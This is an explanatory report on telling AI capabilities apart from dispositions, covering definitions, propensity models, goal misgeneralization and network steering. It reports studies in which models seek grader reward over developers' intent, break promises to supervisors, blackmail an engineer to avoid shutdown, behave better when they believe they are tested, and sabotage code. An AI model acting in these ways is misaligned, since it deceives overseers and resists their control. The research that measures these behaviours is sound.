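In *Capabilities*, Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024) argue that capabilities are themselves dispositions. They work on ontologies, which are standard vocabularies that let different databases describe the same things in the same terms, and they found that education, engineering and the US Department of Defense all defined "capability" differently. They define a capability as a disposition whose realisation some organism or group of organisms has, or once had, an interest in. By "interest" they mean a stake, whether or not the organism knows it has one. For example, a person has an interest in their pancreas producing insulin even if they have never heard of insulin.

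Beverley and colleagues count capabilities as dispositions because capabilities pass their test for whether a property is grounded inside its bearer. A property passes if the bearer would have to change physically to gain or lose it. Steel can't lose its ability to cut softer metals without changing physically, so that ability is a disposition. A lecturer can gain tenure when somebody else signs a document, so they call tenure a role. They also exclude a temporary manager's authority to give orders, although people do call it a "capability".

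The test works less well for software. Beverley and colleagues hold that a program, considered as a pattern that anyone can copy, has no capabilities, and that only the hardware running it does. But loading a new system prompt and loading new weights both change the physical state of the computer's memory. Both count as changes inside the machine, so the test can't separate a masked tendency from a deleted one until someone decides which parts of the memory belong to the model.

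On this definition, a capability is a disposition that someone has an interest in, and that interest lies outside the network. Suppose that part of a network responds to red tiles. If nobody has any use for this response, it is a mere disposition. If a customer then wants the network to find red tiles, it becomes a capability, even though the network's weights are the same. Researchers therefore couldn't detect the difference by examining weights or activations, and no training method could put capabilities in one part of a network and mere dispositions in another. The definition also puts the boundary in an odd place for AI developers. They have an interest in a model refusing to write phishing emails, so its tendency to refuse is a capability. A tendency to write them would also be a capability, because criminals have an interest in it.

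Beverley and colleagues consider several objections, including that the definition contains a hidden judgement about which dispositions are good. They answer with the example of a man who has no conscience and is willing to kill. Most of us wouldn't call these traits a capability, but a drug cartel hiring for its private army would. The judgement is relative to somebody's interests, and we can use the definition without endorsing those interests.

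Another objection is that capabilities become too easy to create if someone only has to want something. They reply that an interest has to concern particular things that one can affect. Wanting a squeaky hinge to stop squeaking doesn't give every slippery substance in the world a capability. It may also seem strange that a disposition could become a capability without changing, but they say that it does change in one respect, because it gains a relation to someone. They accept that if a man has a brain tumour and his enemies want him dead, the tumour has capabilities.

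These replies are reasonable for a database vocabulary, but they don't help a developer decide what to delete, which Beverley and colleagues weren't trying to do. The first half of their definition is still useful without the second. If abilities and tendencies are both dispositions with a basis in the thing that has them, there is no reason to expect a network to have a separate kind of processing for each. A developer can instead ask about particular dispositions, each with its own trigger and response. In the grid with two tiles, the agent responds to a red tile by representing the tile's location, and it responds to having two routes available by taking the red one. Whether these two dispositions have separate causal bases depends on the network, not on anyone's interests.

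### A curve with an ideal band

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* distinguishes capabilities from propensities by how each affects success. More of a capability never makes success less likely, but too much or too little of a propensity can.

The standard model for capabilities gives each test-taker a level θ and each question a difficulty b:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

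The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the parameter a sets how steeply the probability rises as θ passes b. At θ = b, the chance of success is one half.

For a propensity, each question has an ideal band from b_l to b_u. Imagine having to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, a much stronger preference for red would do no harm, so the band is wider. The formula multiplies two curves, one for having too little of the propensity and one for having too much:

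P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ))

Here a′ and A are corrections. With r for half the width of the band,

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

They make success certain in the middle of the band and about as likely as not at its edges, however wide it is.

The capability model is the special case in which θ can never be too high, so b_u goes to infinity. The second curve and A then go to 1 and a′ goes to a, which leaves σ(a(θ − b_l)), the standard formula with b_l as the difficulty.

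One question in the red-and-blue test offers a red car that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that does 14.9 and a yellow one that does 21.2. Yellow is the right answer on fuel efficiency, and a positive θ means a preference for red. A language model, GPT-4.1, used a written scale to set the band for each question, and for this one it chose −2 to +2. So r = 2, and if a = 1, then a′ is about 1.65 and A about 1.08. For a model with a mild preference for red, at θ = 1,

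P(success) ≈ 1.08 × σ(4.95) × σ(1.65) ≈ 1.08 × 0.993 × 0.839 ≈ 0.90

The middle column below shows the same calculation at other levels. The right-hand column has the same lower limit but no upper limit, as for a capability.

| θ | Chance of success, band from −2 to +2 | Chance of success, no upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 17% | 27% |
| −2 | 54% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 88% |
| +1 | 90% | 95% |
| +3 | 17% | 99% |

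Whether a trait has an upper limit depends on a test's questions and which answers count as correct. If the cautious answer were always correct, risk aversion would have no upper limit and would enter the formula in the same way as a capability. The distinction between capabilities and dispositions is precise, but it describes how a trait relates to a task, not how a network is organised internally.

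The researchers tested the formula by giving twelve language models system prompts asking for seven levels of each of four propensities: colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism. They also ran each model with no system prompt. The estimated θ correlated with the prompted level at 0.9 or above in most cases, though for one model's introversion the correlation was only 0.12. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, had an estimated θ of 1.28 towards red and −2.79 for risk aversion, which is extreme risk-seeking. Because the same weights get a different θ with each prompt, θ measures a disposition of the model and its prompt together, so the disposition is not intrinsic in Lewis's sense.

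The researchers then tested whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. They took 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text didn't answer, and trained a classifier on ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities. Adding ratings for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. They repeated this on six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exam questions, with ratings for three of the propensities. The added ratings brought no clear gain (0.0015) when the classifier had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, but a gain of 0.019 when the test benchmark was left out of its training.

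These gains are small, but a large gain would have been surprising because the exam questions had little to do with risk or introversion. The gains appear on unfamiliar tasks, where a prediction would be most useful. The authors expect propensities to matter more in long tasks where a model acts as an agent.

### Changing what the model believes

Two models can give the same answers to every question for different reasons. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The agent seemed disposed to seek coins, but when the researchers moved the coin, it often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end anyway.

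The same ambiguity affects language models that learn from a grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in reinforcement learning. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separate the two by changing what the model believes about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026, and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on those beliefs. It differs from reward hacking, which is a particular way of getting high reward. A model might hack by habitually skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader at all.

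They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if a claim about what the grader wanted were true. They didn't put the claim in a prompt because a capable model may recognise this as a test and act accordingly. The documents describe what someone rewards or prefers but never show an AI acting on it, so that the model can't just copy the behaviour.

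Their first attempts changed one belief at a time, and this failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then gave it documents in which European law required a certain style of code. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns what its grader likes might similarly infer that users like it too. So Højmark and colleagues set the grader against someone else. They make two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader wants feature f and the users want its opposite, and the other learns the reverse. With R for how often a copy's code has the feature,

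gap = R(grader wants f, users want not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, users want f)

A positive gap means that the model tends to use the feature the grader favours. The features are trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model has no other reason to use one over the other.

This is much like Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is trying to add two numbers, except that the tester changes a belief instead of the question.

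Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. In conflicts involving only users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, the gaps stayed small or changed comparatively little. So the training hadn't just made the model more responsive to authority in general.

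In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted tasks finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty |
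|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A tester who saw only the 9% would have thought the late checkpoint more honest than the early one, even though the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted.

Like Martin's device, the documents might have created the tendency that Højmark and colleagues were trying to measure. They acknowledge this, and there is some sign of side effects. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking well below where it had started, perhaps by making honesty more salient. But such effects can't easily explain why the same documents produced a larger gap late in the run than early on. The method also gave sensible results on models with known dispositions. In a test of short programming problems, models trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership each sided with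 the intended party, though on three harder tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Redwood Research had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on coding tasks. That version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original.

That is a fairly good case that the late checkpoint was more disposed to follow its grader, but it comes from one training run. A gap of zero would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have failed to recall the documents when it mattered. A model might think about graders when it writes code but never in casual conversation, so Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model *on a specified range of inputs*.

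### Over what range of situations?

Every disposition needs a range of this kind. Let D be a set of situations, with a weight D(s) for how much each situation s counts. A model's tendency to do X over D is then

T(M, X, D) = Σ D(s) · P(M does X | s)

where the sum runs over the situations and the weights add up to 1. Suppose that a model blackmails people in 1% of situations that resemble a well-known test and in 20% of other situations where it has the opportunity. If the test-like situations make up 90% of D, its tendency to blackmail is 2.9%. If they make up 10%, it is 18.1%. The model is the same, and neither figure is wrong.

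Capabilities are also relative to a set of elicitation methods. Adding a method can never lower the best score, but adding situations to D can move a tendency in either direction. One act of blackmail doesn't show that a model blackmails people often, and a thousand refusals in similar situations are little evidence of how it would behave in different ones.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in practice in *Teaching Claude Why*. In 2025 their company, Anthropic, had reported that models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried to train this out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned the model on the responses in which it behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell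 only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation reduced it to about 3%, and training on a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

The training didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations than the tests. The tests alone would suggest that the disposition had almost gone. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. In the notation above, T had fallen almost to zero for the tests' D but had hardly moved for the audits' D.

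Training worked better with a different dataset, made up of conversations in which a *user* facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the model answers carefully. The model itself is never in a dilemma and has no opportunity to blackmail anyone. Three million tokens of this advice lowered the rate on the tests as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas had, and the resulting model also did better in the audit.

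Even small details of a situation can change how often a model misbehaves. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In the original study, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. A developer who reports a rate of misbehaviour should therefore say which names and system prompts the tests used, and how often the model seemed to take them for tests. Even then, the rate won't cover situations nobody has thought of. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in more recent models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

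How far the effects of training spread also provides evidence about causal bases. If training on advice changes what a model does when it could commit blackmail, the two kinds of behaviour probably depend on some of the same processing. If training on blackmail dilemmas changes little else, the model may have learned a response to that kind of story and kept whatever produces harmful behaviour elsewhere. This evidence is indirect because training on advice might have altered several separate mechanisms at once, and rates of behaviour alone can't show whether it did.

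## Can a network's computation be divided into the two?

Someone who knew exactly what the grid agent would do in every arrangement of the tiles still couldn't tell how much of its behaviour was skill and how much was preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a similar result about people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They asked whether an AI system could learn what someone wants by watching their behaviour, and assumed the most favourable case, in which the system already has a perfect description of the person's policy.

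They describe a person by two functions. A reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation, and a planner p turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The reward function is the closest match here to a disposition, and the planner is the closest to a set of capabilities, although a bias in the planner is also a tendency.

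For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner ignores its input and always outputs π. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

### One policy, five descriptions

For example, an agent on a grid might always take a shortest path to the red tile. If red is two squares to its west and blue is three squares to its east, it moves west. Each of the following pairs produces that move and every other move the agent would ever make.

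| Planner | Reward | The agent on this description |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the shortest path to whatever earns the most reward | 1 for reaching red | Wants red and plans well |
| Outputs π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and moves by habit |
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move that π makes, 0 for the rest | Wants each step for its own sake |
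| Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move that π makes, 0 for the rest | Hates each step and always picks the worst |
| Finds the shortest path to whatever earns the *least* reward | −1 for reaching red | Hates red and plans backwards |

An agent that pursues red might move by habit, in which case the pursuit is entirely in its planner, or it might want each step for its own sake, in which case the pursuit is entirely in its reward. Its behaviour is compatible with both, so the pursuit could be called all capability or all disposition.

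The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Take any compatible pair (p, R), including the sensible one. A program for the pair becomes a program for π if one adds an instruction to apply p to R. A program for π becomes a program for the habit-driven pair, written (p_π, 0), with another short addition. So

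K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are small in any reasonable programming language. The two pairs that reward or punish each step satisfy similar inequalities. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so an agent that wants red and one that hates red but plans backwards are about equally complex. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the habit-driven planner runs about as fast as the policy itself.

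This shows that simplicity can't favour the sensible pair by much. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that, for people, it favours the degenerate pairs, because any sensible description of a human being would be very long. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as rational wherever people disagree.

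The conjecture looks doubtful for the grid agent. "Find the shortest path to red" is probably the shortest program for its policy, and a degenerate pair would need that program plus a little more. Even for people, the sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the simplest way to generate their behavior. The argument may also be too broad. One could describe the history of the universe by "laws" that just list every event, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

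These replies don't refute the inequality, though. The sensible pair might be simpler, but only by a few lines of code, and the choice of programming language could reverse the result. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we have to add assumptions about planners and rewards that no amount of observation can supply.

### Skills that outlast the goal

With such assumptions, behaviour can sometimes distinguish a failure of skill from a failure of preference. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that stay competent in unfamiliar situations but pursue the wrong goal. Their definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Either it is an "agent", which pursues some reward R, or it is a "device" d, which follows a policy without aiming at anything:

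p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over rewards R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices d

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or device. A policy's goal has misgeneralised if the policy earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a grid, allowing only rewards of 1 on a single square and 0 elsewhere. One policy kept going to the square where the goal had been in training, and the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. The probability was 0.07 for another policy, which had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a different square. The test works because the restriction on rewards rules out the degenerate explanation that a policy is rewarded for every step it happens to take. Langosco and colleagues admit that a useful list of allowed rewards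 is hard to write for complicated environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never define "low reward".

The video-game agent that ran past its coin comes from the same work. The game, CoinRun, generates a new level full of enemies and obstacles each time, so the agent learned to run and jump well in general. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. The agent learned to run and jump because the levels varied, but it also needed the coin's position to vary to learn what to run towards.

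That is good evidence that a target and the skills for reaching it can generalise differently, but it doesn't show that they are in different parts of the network. An agent that always heads right might have no representation of a goal, because heading right could be built into the way it runs and jumps.

In another test, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. This distinguishes "go right" from "go to the wall", which had meant the same behaviour in training. The agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. These agents also have a critic, a component that estimates future reward during training and so guides what the policy learns. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Someone looking for the agent's goal in the critic would have found a clear preference for the wall, but the agent didn't behave as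 if it had one.

A later, more systematic study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained agents with over 100 training pipelines and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It asks whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict which goal it will pursue. Answering this doesn't require finding the goal inside the network.

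An agent's behavior in training may not settle how finely to describe its goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line was in the way, it went to the gem 89% of the time. "Seeks yellow" and "seeks lines" had described its behavior in training equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this problem has no general solution. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and a researcher who probes the mouse's brain still has to decide which of these to look for. They conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective quantity and that measuring it shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

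Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores how well one can predict behaviour by assuming that it maximises a given reward. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so aimless wandering fits that assumption as well as any other behaviour does. The measure gives wandering a score of zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that it would give every possible behaviour the same score. One response, which they credit to Everitt and colleagues, is to measure an agent's capabilities separately, work out the best it could do with them, and see how close it comes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability, and supplements behavioural tests by looking for beliefs and plans in the model's activations.

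### Cutting the network in two

Looking inside does help in principle. If the shortest program for the habit-driven agent computes a path to red, anyone who reads the program will find the path-finding there, whatever the pair calls it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. She calls Bob's bet, which ends the hand. She may want his money and expect to win, because few hands could beat hers. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose, because he has been playing so confidently. Her move is the same, but the algorithms differ:

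- Estimate the chance of winning from the *cards*, and call if it is *above* one half.
- Estimate the chance of winning from *Bob's behaviour*, and call if it is *below* one half.

This is clear because the variables have names. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the inference depends on the assumption that the names mean what they seem to, and a neural network's activations don't have names. *Learning human preferences*, an essay that builds on their result, distinguishes knowing an algorithm from knowing what its parts are for. Someone with a complete diagram of an agent could label one box "beliefs" and another "preferences", then swap the labels without changing the diagram. They could even reduce both boxes to wires that pass information along and assign everything else to the "action selector", which would give the habit-driven agent again.

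The same thing happens with a network's layers. Write the policy as

π(s) = D(C(s))

where C computes features of the situation s, and D uses them to choose an action. It is tempting to call C the capabilities and D the disposition. But if the network applies layers f₁, f₂, …, fₙ in turn, then for every k from 1 to n − 1,

C = fₖ ∘ … ∘ f₁ and D = fₙ ∘ … ∘ fₖ₊₁

is a factorisation of this form (the symbol ∘ means that the function on its right acts first). A chain of 15 layers has 14 of them. There are more, because for any reversible recoding T of the features, T ∘ C and D ∘ T⁻¹ also give exactly the same policy. So the fact that a policy has the form D(C(s)) tells us nothing about it. Every network's policy does.

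Imagine a grid agent that finds the tiles, then finds a path to each, then picks a path, then moves. These are the possible places to cut:

| Cut after | C outputs | D still has to |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the tiles | The tiles' positions | Find paths, pick one, move |
| Finding the paths | A path to each tile | Pick a path, move |
| Picking a path | The path to red | Move |

Most people would divide the computation after the network finds the paths, which fits Cloud and colleagues' example of a disposition. Their definitions don't produce this division, because picking red is also necessary for going to red. If necessity is the test, every step that affects the behaviour counts as a capability, leaving no dispositions.

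Deleting a part shows how much the behaviour depends on it, but not what kind of part it is. A better test is to *replace* everything after the cut. Cloud and colleagues already judge a removal in this way, by whether any later layers could recover the capability. Turned into a definition, this would be

C supports X ⇔ for some D in 𝒟, the policy D(C(s)) does X

where 𝒟 is the set of replacements that one allows. The step that picks red is now no obstacle, since another step could do its job. But if 𝒟 contains every possible function, the raw image of the grid already supports going to red, because some D could do all the work itself. The answer depends on 𝒟 in the same way that a capability score depends on the permitted elicitation methods.

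Suppose 𝒟 contains only small modules, which can compare the lengths of two paths and follow one of them. Suppose also that C has to support going to the red tile, the blue tile, the nearer tile or the farther tile. A cut after finding the tiles fails because D is too small to find the paths. A cut after picking a path also fails, because D no longer has the path that wasn't picked. Only a cut between finding the paths and picking one passes. This is an improvement because it gives the expected answer without relying on labels.

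It works because the imagined agent computes a path to blue that it never uses. A network trained only to reach red might not compute that path, and then no cut would pass because there would be no division to find. Agents trained on many tasks are more promising. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes Richens and Everitt's 2024 proof that an agent that does well under a rich enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. But one recovers this model by querying the agent with different inputs, so the proof doesn't establish that the model occupies a separate part of the network.

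### Changing the target

The most convincing repair is to look for something in the network that one can change to give the agent a different target. Let v be a variable inside the network, such as an activation or a group of them. Let S(t, v = x) be how reliably the agent reaches target t by a near-shortest path when someone fixes v at x. Then v is retargetable over a set of targets T if

for every t in T, there is a value xₜ such that S(t, v = xₜ) ≈ S(red, v as it was)

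On this proposal, v carries the disposition, because changing it alters where the agent goes and not how well it gets there.

Retargetability can differ between two agents that behave identically. Suppose an agent, a red tile and a blue tile are on a 5 × 5 grid with no walls, where they can be arranged in 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways. One agent is a short search program with a variable called "target", set to "red". The other is a table that lists the program's move for each of the 13,800 arrangements. They have the same policy, so any pair of planner and reward that fits one also fits the other. Changing "red" to "blue" in the program sends that agent to the blue tile from anywhere on the grid, but changing a single entry in the table doesn't. Someone could rewrite the thousands of rows in which red and blue call for different moves, but they would have to find the paths to blue themselves,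 so the skill would come from them and not from the table.

An experimenter who edits a network's internals can therefore learn things that can't be determined from its policy. But the experimenter still couldn't distinguish an agent that seeks red from one that hates red and chooses the actions that serve its preferences worst, if both store the colour in the same variable. This difference hardly matters to a developer who wants to delete that variable.

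The set of targets does matter. Suppose an agent has two tables, one for red and one for blue, and a switch that selects between them. The switch is retargetable over red and blue, though the agent has no general ability to find paths, and it would be useless for a green tile. Cloud and colleagues' agent with two kinds of destination, called Diamond and Ghost, has a similar design. It has two modules, each of which receives the entire grid, and a separate gate that mixes their outputs:

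mixture = Γ(s) · E_Diamond(s) + (1 − Γ(s)) · E_Ghost(s)

Γ looks like a disposition, because setting it to 1 should send the agent to Diamond. But the design doesn't require the two modules to share their path-finding, so deleting the Ghost module could remove a preference, a skill, or both, depending on which of its skills the Diamond module has also learned.

A more awkward problem is that changing what an agent *perceives* also changes where it goes. Suppose the search program stores the position of the red tile, and someone overwrites it with the position of an empty square. The agent will walk to the empty square by a good path, so the stored position passes the test if T is a set of squares. But Cloud and colleagues give finding the red tile as an example of a capability.

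Moving the tiles shows which of the two edits was made. If the edit changed the target from red to blue, the agent should follow the blue tile wherever it goes, and its record of where red is should still be correct. If the edit overwrote red's position, the agent goes to the same square whatever is there. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) uses edits of this kind on a network that predicts simulated agents' goals from their behavior. The network has separate channels for an agent's beliefs and desires. The tests edit each channel and compare the network's new prediction with what a simulated agent would do if its beliefs or desires really changed in that way. As the paper notes, a network could attribute goals accurately without separating beliefs from desires, so accuracy alone isn't evidence of the separation. Researchers could try the same pair of edits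 on a network that acts.

### The cheese in the maze

The best-known attempt to retarget a trained network is by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. After training, when the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner.

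The network didn't choose between the two routes at random. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes diverge at some square. Always predicting that the network would go to the cheese would be right in 71.4% of them, while a simple statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, was right in 82.4%. Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they allowed for the number of steps, which is odd because the network can't move through walls. They suggest that seeing cheese nearby prompts the network to pursue it.

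About halfway through the network they found 11 channels, out of 128, that track where the cheese is. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mainly, though not purely, through the position of the cheese.

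Then they set one of that layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to it. In 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting actual cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways they hadn't found.

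Mini and colleagues describe these channels as goal representations. The channels can be retargeted, at least partly, to different squares of the maze. But the edits look much more like overwriting the red tile's position than like changing "red" to "blue". The network acts as if the cheese were somewhere else, and it sometimes fails to go to the edited location, just as it sometimes fails to go to real cheese. We would expect this if the edit changed where the network registers cheese but not whatever determines whether it heads for the cheese or the corner.

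A second kind of edit has the same ambiguity. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference in activations a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. This could look like removing a disposition, but they found that the subtraction is often equivalent to the network not seeing the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect on how likely the network was to seek cheese, though one might expect a vector for the strength of a disposition to work in both directions. They made a similar vector for the corner by altering the maze so that its top-right point was higher. Adding it drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects, which is some evidence that the network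 processes cheese and corner separately.

The experiment found part of what Cloud and colleagues would call a capability, the detection of the cheese, and showed that one can steer a network by manipulating it. It didn't find a counterpart of g, the number that determines which destination the network chooses. The dependence on distance suggests that there may be no such number and that the network instead calculates its destination in each maze.

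Such a calculation would itself require capabilities. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point about agents that propose explicit targets for themselves and evaluate them. These agents come close to having a variable called "target". But to reject a bad target, an agent has to judge whether and how it could reach that target, which depends on its capabilities. If the maze network chooses between cheese and corner by estimating the distance to the cheese, deleting the part that chooses could also damage its ability to judge distances.

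## Does fine-tuning change what a model can do or only what it does?

When a little fine-tuning makes a model succeed at a task, testers often infer that the capability was latent, meaning that the model's weights already supported it but its ordinary behaviour didn't show it. This inference is valid only if the fine-tuning didn't create the capability.

A developer who wants to delete a dangerous skill needs to know whether fine-tuning created the skill or only made the model use one it already had. If fine-tuning created it, the original model has no such skill to delete.

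### Searching parameters instead of inputs

The researchers who outlined plans for selective modularity in 2025 also put this question formally. Let f(x, θ) be the model's output on input x when its parameters are θ, and let θ* be its parameters after training. A tester tries a set of inputs, X_test, and gets no bad outputs, but some untested input x′ might still produce one. Nobody can try every input. A tester can, however, change the parameters slightly and see whether bad outputs appear on the inputs in X_test. This would be a good substitute if

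f(x′, θ*) is bad for some x′ ⇒ f(x, θ′) is bad for some x in X_test and some θ′ near θ*

The assumption is that for every input that would trigger bad behaviour, some small change to the model's parameters would have the same effect. If that is true, and no small change produces bad behaviour, then no input does either.

The implication goes only one way. Inferring a latent capability from successful fine-tuning requires the converse, that if some θ′ near θ* behaves badly, then some input would make the original model behave badly too. The same researchers warn that this may be false, because even a little fine-tuning might add a new capability or change how an existing one is expressed in a way that no new input would. The test would then overestimate the original model's capabilities, and safety measures that relied on it might be far too strict.

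It is also unclear how near θ′ must be to θ*. If θ′ can be anything, success is not evidence about θ*, just as with an elicitation set that has no limit on effort. If θ′ must be extremely close, the search may miss behaviour that an unusual prompt would bring out. Fine-tuning also follows a single path through the parameters, so when it fails to produce bad behaviour, it may have missed a nearby θ′ that does.

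### A thin layer over old skills

In some early experiments, researchers built small models so that they could see what fine-tuning had changed. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as having a capability if, on the relevant inputs, a simple linear function of the activations at some layer gives the right answer. By this definition, a model can have a capability even when its output is wrong.

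Researchers trained a small language model on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs. In one version, 99.9% of the counting tasks were to count *a*s and 0.1% were to count *b*s. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*s, using strings that had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get these right by counting the *a*s and adding one.

The model seems to have learned the shortcut. It did well only on strings where the shortcut works, and it got much worse at counting *a*s when asked to. But after fine-tuning with small steps, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a*s and made it worse at the new task. The number of *a*s could also still be read from its activations. Jain and colleagues call the small addition made by fine-tuning a "wrapper". In this report's terms, the model kept the capability, but fine-tuning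 changed how the model used it.

They also took several models that write simple children's stories, trained them to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The table compares one of these models with a model that had seen no twists in pretraining.

| Steps of training to write twists | Stories with a twist, twists trained out earlier | Stories with a twist, none in pretraining |
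|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models start at the same rate, so a tester couldn't have told them apart from their stories alone. After 30 steps the difference is large, which is good evidence that the first model had kept some latent capability. After 3,000 steps the difference has disappeared, so success after long fine-tuning is poor evidence of a latent capability. Even quick success is weak evidence without a comparison model.

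Fine-tuning sometimes did more than add a wrapper. In a model whose counting program the researchers had written into the weights by hand, larger training steps changed the underlying computation, as long as the data offered no shortcut. The grammar model that had seen hardly any tasks about *b* could also learn to count *b*s properly if the steps were large enough and the shortcut sometimes failed. So these experiments include at least one skill that fine-tuning mostly created.

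### The same circuit, with additions

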